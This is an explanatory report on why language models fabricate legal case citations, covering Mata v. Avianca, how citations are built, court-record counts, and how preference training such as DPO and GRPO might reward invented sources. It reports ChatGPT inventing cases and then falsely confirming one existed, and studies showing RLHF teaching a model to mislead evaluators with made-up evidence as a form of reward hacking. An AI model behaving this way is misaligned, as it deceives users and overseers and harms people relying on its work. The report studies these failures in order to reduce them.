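# Training language models to prefer real legal citations over fabricated ones

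## What fabricated case citations are and how preference training works

Lawyers in the United States argue from past decisions. A brief that asks a judge to extend a deadline has to cite an earlier case in which a court extended one. The citation is a short string of names and numbers that tells the reader where to find the decision. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write citations fluently, but some of these citations are fabricated, meaning they refer to a case, statute or other work that does not exist. Courts in dozens of countries have now had to deal with fabricated citations.

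A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large collection of it. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on comparisons between better and worse ones. The training on comparisons, called preference training, strongly affects how a chatbot's answers read. Some researchers hope to use it to reduce fabrication by marking the answer with the real citation as the better one in each comparison. Judging that idea requires knowing how citations go wrong and what the training formulas take as input.

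### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca because a metal serving cart struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca argued that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted cases in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. His firm's research subscription gave him little access to federal decisions, so he used ChatGPT, which he thought was "like a super search engine". Judge P. Kevin Castel reviewed the prompts in his June 2023 order in *Mata v. Avianca*. Schwartz first asked for an argument and received general explanations that cited no cases. He then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, and the chatbot "complied by making them up".

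Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing, which reached the court on 1 March 2023, without reading any of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of them. The court could not find several either and ordered copies, and the two lawyers submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real, it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and could be found on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two big commercial databases. Castel found that both men had acted in bad faith, and wrote that the record would look quite different if they had owned up in March or April. He fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. *AI Hallucination Cases*, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database of such rulings, lists a further penalty of letters of explanation to the client and to each judge whose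 name appeared on an invented opinion.

### The parts of a citation

The order itself has this citation:

*Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, 678 F. Supp. 3d 443 (S.D.N.Y. 2023)

The names are the two sides in the case, with the plaintiff first. "F. Supp. 3d" is the third series of the *Federal Supplement*, a reporter, or set of volumes that collects court decisions. This decision starts on page 443 of volume 678. The parentheses contain the court (the federal trial court for the Southern District of New York) and the year. Many decisions never appear in a printed reporter, so lawyers cite them by a database number such as "2022 WL 17543173", made up of the year, Westlaw's initials and a serial number.

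Each part of a citation is easy to imitate. The names can be a surname and a company, which should be an airline if the dispute is about a flight. The reporter comes from a short list of abbreviations that are common in legal text. The volume and page are numbers that, unlike bank card numbers, have no check digit that would reveal most fakes, so any volume up to the newest and any page up to a thousand or so looks right. The court and year have to fit the reporter and volume, but language models learn this kind of regularity well.

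One of the fabricated cases in Mata was "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd., 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)". Volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*'s third series contains appeals decisions from 2019, but Castel found that page 1339 falls within *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of a different appeals court that begins on page 1291. The text that ChatGPT supplied for Varghese cited "Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp." at 738 F.2d 1153 (11th Cir. 1984). That volume, first page, court and year belong to a real decision, *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*, and only the party names are false.

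Producing the right string from memory is far harder. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) took 1,000 real American opinions, turned each into a lawyer's question, and asked 21 models for the authorities that the court had cited. The models worked closed-book, with no documents to consult, and the best scored 6.80 out of 100. The scoring requires exact numbers ("231 Ariz. 150" does not match "231 Ariz. 145") and counts a real, relevant case as a miss if the court did not cite it. The score therefore indicates how rarely these models could recall the exact authorities a court had used, rather than how often they fabricated citations.

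### Four failures

Varghese is a clear example of a decision that does not exist. The clerk of the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court that supposedly issued it, confirmed that no party named Varghese had appeared there since electronic filing began in 2010.

A citation can also attach false details to a real case. *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines Co.* is a 1996 Supreme Court decision at 516 U.S. 217, but in Mata it was cited as a 2008 Eleventh Circuit decision at 516 F.3d 1237. Only the volume number was right. Similarly, *In re BDC 56 LLC* is at 330 F.3d 111 but was cited as 330 B.R. 466. A reader who follows such a reference finds a different case, so this report counts it as fabricated too. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Patty Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) similarly count a citation as hallucinated if no such case exists or if the name and the reporter reference belong to different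 cases. "Hallucinated" is the field's word for false model output that reads as true.

The fake Varghese opinion cited a real case, *In re Rimstat, Ltd.*, 212 F.3d 1039 (7th Cir. 2000), with the correct name and numbers. But it relied on the case for a point about bankruptcy, and *Rimstat* is about sanctions for lawyers' misconduct. This is a misgrounded citation, meaning that the source is real but does not support the statement it is cited for. It passes an existence check, which tests only whether the source exists. Catching it takes a support check, which requires a person or a program to read the decision. Lawyers themselves find this error hard to correct. Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case of November 2026 in which a partner "corrected" his brief by deleting the quotation marks around invented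 quotations but left the wrong descriptions of the cases in place.

The remaining failure is citing authority that is no longer in force, a problem much older than chatbots. Castel recalls *United States v. Salameh*, in which a judge admonished a lawyer in 1993 for resting an argument on a single decision without mentioning that a higher court had vacated it (set it aside). A vacated decision can pass both checks, because it is real and may say exactly what the lawyer claims.

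### The court record

Charlotin began his database in April 2025. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Amanda Robert, 2026). The quarterly figures for 2026 fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and he does not think the total is high, all things considered.

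The fall is probably real, but it is less certain than it looks because decisions reach the database late. On 12 October Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 2,184 entries. The November total is 2,217 without its 117 fourth-quarter cases, so at least 33 decisions from before October were added after Vaquill's count. The third quarter would need 59 more to match the second. Other evidence counts against a fall. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that the Canadian tracker Courtready had 8 decisions for 2024, 104 for 2025 and 146 for the first nine months of 2026. By early November, 230 of its 284 decisions involved cases that do not exist. Liu and colleagues also found that fabrication has not fallen steadily from one generation of ChatGPT to the next.

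These numbers don't show how often filings contain false citations. Charlotin lists rulings in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, typically false citations but also other invented content, and nobody knows how many filings with false citations went unnoticed. Some of these rulings impose no penalty. In *Mercante v. Tarzia*, which a Brooklyn federal judge decided on 2 October 2026, a lawyer had cited a nonexistent case, "A.M. v. City of New York", under the Westlaw number quoted above. The judge found a violation of the rule on lawyers' duty to check their filings but declined to impose sanctions, as Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse* (2026) recounts.

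The mix of errors is more useful for thinking about training. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports a breakdown by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 documented errors: 53% invented cases, 26% misrepresentations of real ones and 20% false quotations. Invented cases may be overrepresented, since they are the easiest of these errors for an opponent to prove. Even so, eliminating only invented cases would leave many errors in place.

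### How researchers measured fabrication

Counts of fabricated citations in court filings include only those that lawyers failed to catch. To learn what models produce, researchers have to question them and check the answers, and the results depend heavily on the questions.

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) was an early effort. One of its tasks gave a model the reporter citation and year of a case and asked for its main holding, the point of law that the court decided. Liu and colleagues explain that the labels for this task came from comparing two outputs from a model for inconsistency, without an answer key. This method catches a model that contradicts itself but misses one that repeats the same error. When Liu and colleagues checked 300 of these entries by hand against Westlaw, they found only 42 free of hallucination. The models are now several generations old,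 so the figure is out of date. It also measures false accounts of cases whose citations the researchers supplied, so it is a poor guide to how often a model invents a citation.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani et al., 2024), published in a law journal in 2025, tested commercial legal research tools that use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection of documents and then write an answer from the results. One vendor had promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, which is the most quoted result in the field. They hallucinated less often than GPT-4, the general-purpose model in the comparison.

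That range refers to hallucinated answers, meaning answers that are incorrect or that cite a source that does not support them. A tool that links only to real cases can still hallucinate under this definition by misstating one of them. The range therefore does not estimate how often these products invent cases, although later writers often use it that way. Readers could easily take it that way from UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), which gives the range without the definition just before discussing hallucinated authority in court filings.

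Liu and colleagues came closest to measuring invented citations alone. They gave eight ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents, collected more than 8,000 case citations, and looked them up in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free archive of opinions. They counted errors per citation, so a brief with one false citation out of ten has an error rate of 10%, compared with 100% if errors are counted per answer. Their method does not count misgrounded citations, so it gives a lower bound on the errors in a brief.

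### From examples to preferences

In the training methods described here, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is an answer, made up of tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, which are words or pieces of words. The model gives each token a probability based on the prompt and the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the probability of the whole answer, where $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

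Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has the model imitate example answers. Training lowers this loss, in which $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before token $t$:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the loss is a sum over the tokens of an example answer, and it falls as those tokens become more probable. A page number is only one or two of those tokens, and each has the same weight as any token in the surrounding words. SFT also has no way to mark an answer as bad.

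A preference pair supplies that: two answers to one prompt, of which someone has marked one as chosen, $y_w$, and the other as rejected, $y_l$. In the older method developers use such pairs to train a reward model, a second network with weights $\phi$ that gives any answer a score $r_\phi(x,y)$. Its loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, which turns a gap between two scores into the probability that the first answer wins:

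$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi)=-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the two answers have equal scores, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Both values depend only on the gap between the scores, so the reward model still learns to score one answer above the other when both cite invented cases.

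Reinforcement learning then has the language model write answers of its own and shifts its weights towards those with high scores:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of prompts, $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, usually straight after SFT. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and the positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers add the penalty because a reward model's scores are reliable only for text similar to its training pairs. The drawback for citations is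 that the penalty also keeps the model close to its earlier behavior, which may include inventing cases.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford University showed in 2023 that one can skip the reward model. For any reward $r$, the objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$, which would be hopeless to compute, cancels. With the model in training put in place of $\pi^*$, what remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

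$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(y_w)-\Delta_\theta(y_l)]\big),\qquad \Delta_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The log-ratio $\Delta_\theta(y)$ measures how much more or less probable an answer has become since training began.

Mata provides an example pair. Suppose the prompt asks for the leading decision on damages for loss of society under the Warsaw Convention, the Montreal Convention's predecessor. The chosen answer is "Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines Co., 516 U.S. 217 (1996)" and the rejected one is "Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines Co., 516 F.3d 1237 (11th Cir. 2008)". Before training, both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that after some steps the chosen answer's log-ratio is +2, making it about 7.4 times as probable as at the start, and the rejected answer's is −3, making it about a twentieth as probable. With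 $\beta=0.1$, the scaled margin is $0.1\times(2-(-3))=0.5$, so $\sigma(0.5)\approx0.62$ and the loss is $-\log 0.62\approx0.47$.

This calculation doesn't depend on whether the chosen case exists, because its only inputs are four probabilities, $\beta$ and a label. Swapping the labels would raise the loss to about 0.97, and further training would then lower it by making the Eleventh Circuit version more probable. The loss also depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 give the same loss of 0.47 as +2 and −3, even though the −1 means that the real citation has become less probable than it was before training.

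When two answers begin with the same tokens, those tokens have the same probabilities in both, so their contributions cancel. For example, if both answers begin "Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines Co., 516", the model learns only from the choice between "U.S. 217 (1996)" and "F.3d 1237 (11th Cir. 2008)", which is the difference it should learn. Most preference pairs, however, compare two differently worded answers of several hundred words. The citation is then only a handful of tokens in a long sum that also reflects differences in tone, length and layout.

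### Group relative policy optimization

Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in 2024. It is a form of reinforcement learning that needs no preference pairs if a program can supply the reward. The model writes a group of $G$ answers $y_1,\dots,y_G$ to one prompt, each answer gets a reward $r_i$, and GRPO measures it against the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

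The advantage $A_i$ is positive for answers better than the group's average, and std is the standard deviation. Training then maximizes

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\!\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

in which $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of its token $t$ under the current weights divided by the probability under the weights that wrote it. Clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio beyond $1\pm\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ a small number such as 0.2, so that one batch of answers cannot move the model far.

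A program that checks citations against a database might give 1 for a real case and 0 for anything else. If one of four answers passes, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the passing answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If all four fail, every reward equals the mean, all the advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing from the reward on that prompt. If closed-book recall is as weak as Chen and colleagues measured, such groups would be common wherever the reward requires a particular authority. A reward for citing any real case is much easier to earn, but a famous decision on an unrelated subject would also earn it.

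The checker determines what counts as a good citation in GRPO, while the preference label on each pair does so in DPO and reward modelling. In ordinary chatbot training, a person or another model has usually assigned that label by comparing two answers. Someone who reads the two Zicherman citations without looking them up has very little basis for preferring one over the other.

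## The view that ordinary preference training rewards invented citations

One explanation for fabricated citations is that preference training rewards them. Raters tend to favor answers that look sourced, and checking a source takes far longer than reading its name. They therefore rate an answer with an invented citation as highly as one with a real citation, and higher than one with none. Training on these preferences, with a reward model or with DPO, then makes the model cite cases more often, whether or not the cases exist.

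The incentive does harm only when the model can't recall a suitable case. The model must then either invent one or leave the citation out, and the reward favors inventing. This situation is common because models' closed-book recall of legal authorities is weak. On this view, fabrication is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured reward while doing worse at what the reward was meant to measure. Larger models would not necessarily fabricate less, because training would still reward fabrication. Kalai and colleagues make a related argument about tests that favor guessing over admitting ignorance.

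This view needs evidence both that raters reward citations they haven't checked and that this causes models to fabricate citations.

### Whether raters reward the look of sources

The best evidence for this view comes from ordinary web users. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 12,000 votes from a website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots with web search and pick the better answer. In a Bradley–Terry model that included features of the answers, citation count had a coefficient of 0.209, so an answer with one more normalized unit of citations than an otherwise equal rival would win about 55% of the votes. A language model then sorted the citations in some 800 conversations by whether the linked page supported the claim. Answers with more supporting citations tended to win more votes (a coefficient of 0.285), but so did answers with more irrelevant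 ones (0.273).

Training can amplify even a slight preference, such as 55%. In the exact solution of the training objective, a reward gap of $r$ between two answers multiplies their relative odds by $e^{r/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$ and a gap of 0.209, the better-cited answer becomes about eight times as likely relative to the other. Real training stops short of the exact solution but moves toward it.

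These results are correlations, and the citations were links to web pages that the chatbots had retrieved, so the irrelevant ones were real but misgrounded. Expert raters also behave differently. *SciArena* (2025) describes a similar platform for scientific questions, where citation count affected votes less and users clearly preferred citations that supported the text. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 12,249 comparisons that researchers had made on that platform, controlling for length and content. A lead of one standard deviation in citation count lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points. In another 169 comparisons, by annotators with PhDs, each standard deviation of mismatch between the in-text citations and the reference list lowered it by 10.1 points. Annotators in both sets could open the cited sources.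 The premise therefore fits casual users better than experts who can check the sources.

Developers often replace human raters with language models, which are cheaper. Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs to four open models that saw only the answers. None showed the annotators' strong penalty for mismatched reference lists. The researchers then corrupted the reference lists. Shuffling the words in titles or changing the publication years cut the models' preference for an answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points, so these models react to what a reference contains. Swapping the web addresses between references cut it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the effect was significant for just two of the four models. Of these changes, the swap most resembles a fabricated case citation, in which each part looks right but the combination is false.

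People also want some kinds of statements sourced more than others. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, showed 402 participants pairs of Wikipedia sentences and asked which one should get a citation. Participants chose medical sentences over those from each of the seven other categories 57% to 76% of the time. Ando and Harada then used DPO to train five models on 1,206 of these pairs. The models' agreement with people's choices rose by an average of 5.8% relative to where each started, but it fell slightly for two of them, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

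Preference data can thus change which sentences a model picks as needing a citation, at least in smaller models. The pairs contain no sources, however, so they teach a model that health claims need citations but not which sources exist. A model with poor recall could respond by inventing a source. Ando and Harada did not test this, and they leave legal claims to future work. They also found that the same Llama model was 27% more likely than people to choose sentences that Wikipedia editors had tagged as needing a citation. They attribute this habit to a different cause, the Wikipedia text in the model's training data.

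### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied what happens when a model is trained using human judgment that is easy to fool. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that uses a separate reward model. They took a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answers, then trained it using a reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a general site for comparing chatbots. Paid evaluators had three minutes per question to decide whether the model was right.

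After this training, the share of answers that evaluators approved rose by 9.4 percentage points, although the model was correct hardly more often. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators' approval rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. A reward model built from judgments of arguments on this specific task produced a similar rise, from 41.0% to 65.1%. A programming experiment that rewarded code for passing two simple tests also produced a similar rise, from 29.6% to 47.9%.

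The model persuaded people partly by making up evidence. It had also done this before the training, but some of that evidence was nonsensical or irrelevant to its answer. After the training, the made-up evidence was more convincing. In one example, the model supported a wrong answer with economic figures presented as quotations, and an evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

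Wen and colleagues also trained models with the true answer as the reward. Correctness improved, and the models' wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. This comparison is the study's most relevant evidence here because it ties the problem to the reward rather than to reinforcement learning in general. However, the study tested reading comprehension and code, not citations, and used small models that are now old. The three-minute limit also resembles the conditions of a paid rater more than those of a lawyer with access to Westlaw.

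### Naboulsi's experiment

Naboulsi (2026) tested the explanation on citations, including legal ones, in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* The paper is a self-funded, single-author preprint. Naboulsi publicly registered his hypotheses and analysis plan before he queried any model.

Naboulsi prepared 900 questions, 300 each on US federal case law, academic papers and medical research. Each domain has 100 questions about known sources, 100 about obscure sources and 100 that are unanswerable. Known sources are real and widely cited, which in law means Supreme Court and federal appeals decisions. Obscure sources are real but rarely cited, such as federal trial court opinions with 2 to 49 later citations. Unanswerable questions ask about sources that do not exist, so any citation given as the answer is false. To make sure these sources did not exist, he searched several databases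 for each invented title and rejected any that closely resembled a real one.

The models were twelve publicly available checkpoints (saved versions of a model's weights) from three series. Two are Tülu 3 series, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, both built on Meta's Llama 3.1, and the third is OLMo 2, with 13 billion. Each series has a base model (which has only learned to continue text), a version after SFT, a version after DPO and a final release. Comparing versions within a series avoids confusing the effects of training with differences between developers.

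Each model answered each question under four prompts:

- the question alone
- the question with a request for at least two academic citations
- the question with a statement that admitting uncertainty is better than a wrong citation
- the question with a request for at least three substantive paragraphs, and no mention of sources

This produced 43,200 answers. Database lookups and a language model with web search labeled the citations, though the model makes errors of its own. Naboulsi counted an answer as fabricating if it contained at least one fabricated citation, and as clean if it contained no citations. A citation to a real work with the wrong year counted as real, but one that paired a real title with another work's authors counted as fabricated.

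### The effect of asking for citations

Asking for citations raised the fabrication rate among post-trained models, meaning all versions after the base model, by 39.5 percentage points, from 34.2% to 73.7%. Among base models it lowered the rate by 8.3 points, from 9.0% to 0.8%. The gap between the two changes is 47.8 points. These estimates come from a statistical model that weights the groups of questions equally. The raw rates show the same pattern, rising from 39.5% to 68.9% among post-trained models and falling from 15.8% to 2.5% among base models. The gap is 33.5 points under the scoring that Naboulsi originally registered, before he corrected a fault in the verification step.

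In law the gap was 42.5 points, or 29.3 under the original scoring. Across all twelve models, 17.9% of answers to the legal questions contained a fabricated citation when the model saw the question alone, and 53.7% did when the prompt asked for citations. Inviting models to admit uncertainty lowered the rate to 7.7%, but it also made them cite less often in every domain.

About 9% of the legal citations could be neither confirmed nor refuted. Naboulsi's main analysis does not count those as fabricated, so the true fabrication rates may be higher. The prompt also specified "academic citations", with authors, title and venue, even when the question was about case law, so a model could comply by inventing a law review article. The 42.5 points therefore cover false citations in answers about case law, not only invented cases.

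Length is not the main reason that requests for citations produce more fabrication. These requests do draw longer answers, which leave more room for mistakes, but so does the prompt for three paragraphs. Post-trained models fabricated in 73.8% of answers to the request for citations and 45.5% of answers to the three-paragraph prompt, a difference of 28.4 points (12.6 under the original scoring). The unanswerable questions are an exception, because the request for a long answer produced more fabrication there than the request for citations, 68.1% against 60.8% across all models.

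Naboulsi later added three checkpoints from his registered plan that he had not yet run: another post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B, and the base and post-trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. With fifteen models, the gap was 41.5 points overall and 40.5 in law. The rise in post-trained models, from 35.2% to 74.9%, was almost the same as before.

The fall in fabrication among base models mostly disappeared because the Qwen base model behaved like the post-trained ones. Its raw fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations, while the rates of the other three base models fell. Naboulsi does not know why. Some developers mix chat-style examples into the training text for base models, which might explain the rise, but that is a guess. If the Qwen model is correctly labeled as a base model, asking for citations can increase fabrication even without preference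 training.

### What changes at each stage of training

The explanation predicts that fabrication should rise when preference training begins. Naboulsi reports the rates for each version, over all questions and prompts:

| Model | Answers that | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | cite any source | 5.3% | 54.9% | 76.1% | 76.3% |
| | contain a fabricated citation | 3.3% | 34.1% | 49.4% | 48.9% |
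| Tülu 3 8B | cite any source | 21.3% | 61.5% | 79.8% | 80.3% |
| | contain a fabricated citation | 9.4% | 35.6% | 51.1% | 52.8% |
| Tülu 3 70B | cite any source | 18.7% | 66.6% | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| | contain a fabricated citation | 9.0% | 28.5% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

Most of the rise in fabricated citations occurs during SFT, which uses no preference pairs. In Naboulsi's statistical model, the odds of a fabricated citation were 10 times the base model's after SFT and 17 times after DPO, and they stayed at 17 in the final release. (The odds are the share of answers with a fabricated citation divided by the share without one.) SFT increased the raw share of answers with a fabricated citation by roughly 20 to 31 percentage points, and DPO added another 12 to 16. Preference training could therefore account for about a third of the increase.

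A defender of the explanation could reply that SFT carries raters' tastes too, because developers choose example answers that look good and often take them from chatbots that have already had preference training. This reply is plausible, but the experiment can't test it.

A more basic problem is that base models hardly cite at all, so they have little opportunity to fabricate. Dividing the second row for each model by the first gives the approximate share of citing answers that contain a fabrication. For Tülu 3 70B, this share is 48% in both the base model and the final release. For OLMo 2, it rises from 62% to 64%. Only Tülu 3 8B shows a large change, from 44% to about two thirds. The comparison is rough, because base models cite on different occasions and give fewer citations when they do. But it suggests that in two of the three series, training mainly made the model cite far more often,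 and did little to change how likely a citing answer was to contain a false citation.

Naboulsi's main prediction about the stages, that fabrication would rise most for obscure sources, failed. On questions about these sources, where a real citation exists but the model is unlikely to remember it, fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final releases, but it rose about as much on questions about known sources. With twelve models, the odds ratio for the extra rise on obscure sources was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21), where 1 means no extra rise, but the study had only a 73% chance of detecting the effect he had registered. With fifteen models, the chance was 83% and the ratio fell to 0.93 (0.86 to 1.01), so a large effect in the predicted direction is unlikely.

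This failure weakens the view less than it seems to, because a rater who never checks citations rewards an invented one equally whether the real source is famous, obscure or nonexistent. The broad version of the explanation therefore gives little reason to expect a special rise for obscure sources. But several other explanations also predict a broad rise, so the result does not provide the distinctive evidence for the view that Naboulsi had hoped to find.

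### A preference model that sees only surface features

Naboulsi built a careless reward to test whether it would favor the models that fabricate more. His preference model uses four features of an answer: the number of citations, how well they follow a standard format, the density of plausible author names, and the density of plausible venues. None of these features shows whether a source exists. He trained the model on 14,400 answers from the Tülu 3 series, half of them from post-trained models, and tested it on 3,600 pairs from OLMo 2, each with one answer from the base model and one from the final release. It ranked the final release's answer higher in 86% of pairs.

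Citation count is the obvious explanation, so he repeated the test on pairs whose counts differed by at most one, and the preference fell to 79%. This control is weak because it includes pairs in which one answer has one citation and the other has none, which are very common because the base model rarely cites. When he kept only pairs with equal counts, the preference fell to 52%, close to chance.

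Naboulsi concludes that his preference model rewards the quantity of citations and that plausible-looking details add almost nothing. The first claim is well supported, but the second rests on very little data. Of the 904 pairs with equal citation counts, 856 were ties, presumably because neither answer cited anything in most of them. The preference model preferred the final release in 38 of the other 48 pairs. Those 48 pairs are too few to show whether a convincing reporter citation scores higher than a clumsy one.

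The 86% also isn't direct evidence about real raters, because Naboulsi describes no human votes in the training data. It shows that a reward for citation count would favor the models that fabricate more. Whether developers' actual rewards do the same depends on who rates the answers, and the votes of web users and researchers support different conclusions.

### What the hidden states contain

A model that fabricates citations might still process real and invented ones differently. Naboulsi looked for such a difference in a compressed copy of Tülu 3 8B using a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally for each token). His registered hypothesis remains untested because it concerned a 70-billion-parameter model, which did not fit on his computer.

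Naboulsi scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random fabricated citation as more suspect than a random real one, where 0.5 is guessing. A probe trained on 4,026 true and false general statements scored 0.947 on new statements of that kind but only 0.434 on citations. Probes trained on shuffled labels often did about as well on citations. A probe trained on the citations themselves scored 0.886 on citations from other questions. Question difficulty does not seem to explain this result, since a probe trained to predict difficulty scored 0.522 on the same task, although his measure of difficulty was coarse.

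This result shows only that, in one small model, a linear classifier can extract information from the hidden states at a citation that is correlated with whether the citation is real or fabricated. Naboulsi does not claim that the model knows a citation is fake. The classifier may be detecting familiarity, since names and titles that were common in the training text probably produce different hidden states from new combinations. The result also does not show that the reward caused the fabrication. If it holds in larger models, it would still be useful, because training might be able to strengthen a distinction that the model already makes. Naboulsi has not tried this.

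The general probe's failure also has a precedent. Wen and colleagues tested a probing method that had almost perfectly detected a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. It did little better than guessing on their own models, so a detector built for one kind of falsehood may not work on another.

### Reward or obedience

The most serious rival explanation is that post-trained models do what the prompt asks. Developers train them to follow instructions, so a model told to give two citations gives two, inventing them if it can't recall them. Most base models ignore the request. This difference would explain both the large gap between base and post-trained models and why most of the rise comes with SFT, where models usually learn to follow instructions. The three-paragraph prompt rules out length as the main cause but not instruction-following, as Naboulsi acknowledges.

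Obedience doesn't fully explain the fabrication either. Post-trained models still fabricated citations in about a third of their answers when the prompt contained only the question, without a request for two references in a standard format. Some of the questions themselves ask for a source, so this behavior was not fully spontaneous.

The evidence lacks an experiment that varies the reward. Naboulsi compared finished checkpoints that other people had trained, so he could not separate the effect of the reward from that of everything else that changes between training stages. All his models were open and had between 8 and 72 billion parameters. He alone labeled the sample of citations used to check the automatic labels, though even perfect labels would not identify the cause.

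A direct test would train three copies of one model from the same SFT checkpoint, using pairs with the same prompts. One copy would learn from ordinary votes, and another from pairs matched for citation count, so that citing more brought no reward. If raters' preference for citations causes fabrication, the second copy should fabricate clearly less when asked for authority. If the model fabricates because it obeys the request, the two copies should fabricate at similar rates. A third copy, trained on labels that count a citation only if the source exists, would show whether changing the reward can also reduce the fabrication that remains after SFT.

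## The view that citations should come from retrieved documents

Labels that favor real citations would remove a bad incentive, but they would not give a model the volume and page of a decision it never learned. People who hold a rival view consider this missing knowledge the main problem. They want software to look up the authority and put its text in the prompt, and developers to train the model to cite only what the prompt contains. The model then has to pick the right document and copy its citation, which should be much easier than recalling one case among millions.

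The argument depends on the claims that models will be wrong about facts their training text rarely mentions and that fine-tuning is a poor way to add such facts later. The theory and most of the experiments concern birthdays, biographies and trivia, although a benchmark now covers American case law too.

### The bound for facts seen once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proved a lower bound on a base model's errors on questions whose answers follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. Knowing some of the answers doesn't help predict the others. The volume and page number of a court decision are nearly as arbitrary, since they can't be inferred from the parties' names.

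The training text in this setting consists of $N$ examples, each a question with its answer. A question is a singleton if it appears with an answer exactly once. The singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, is the number of singletons divided by $N$. With probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate satisfies

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}-\delta$$

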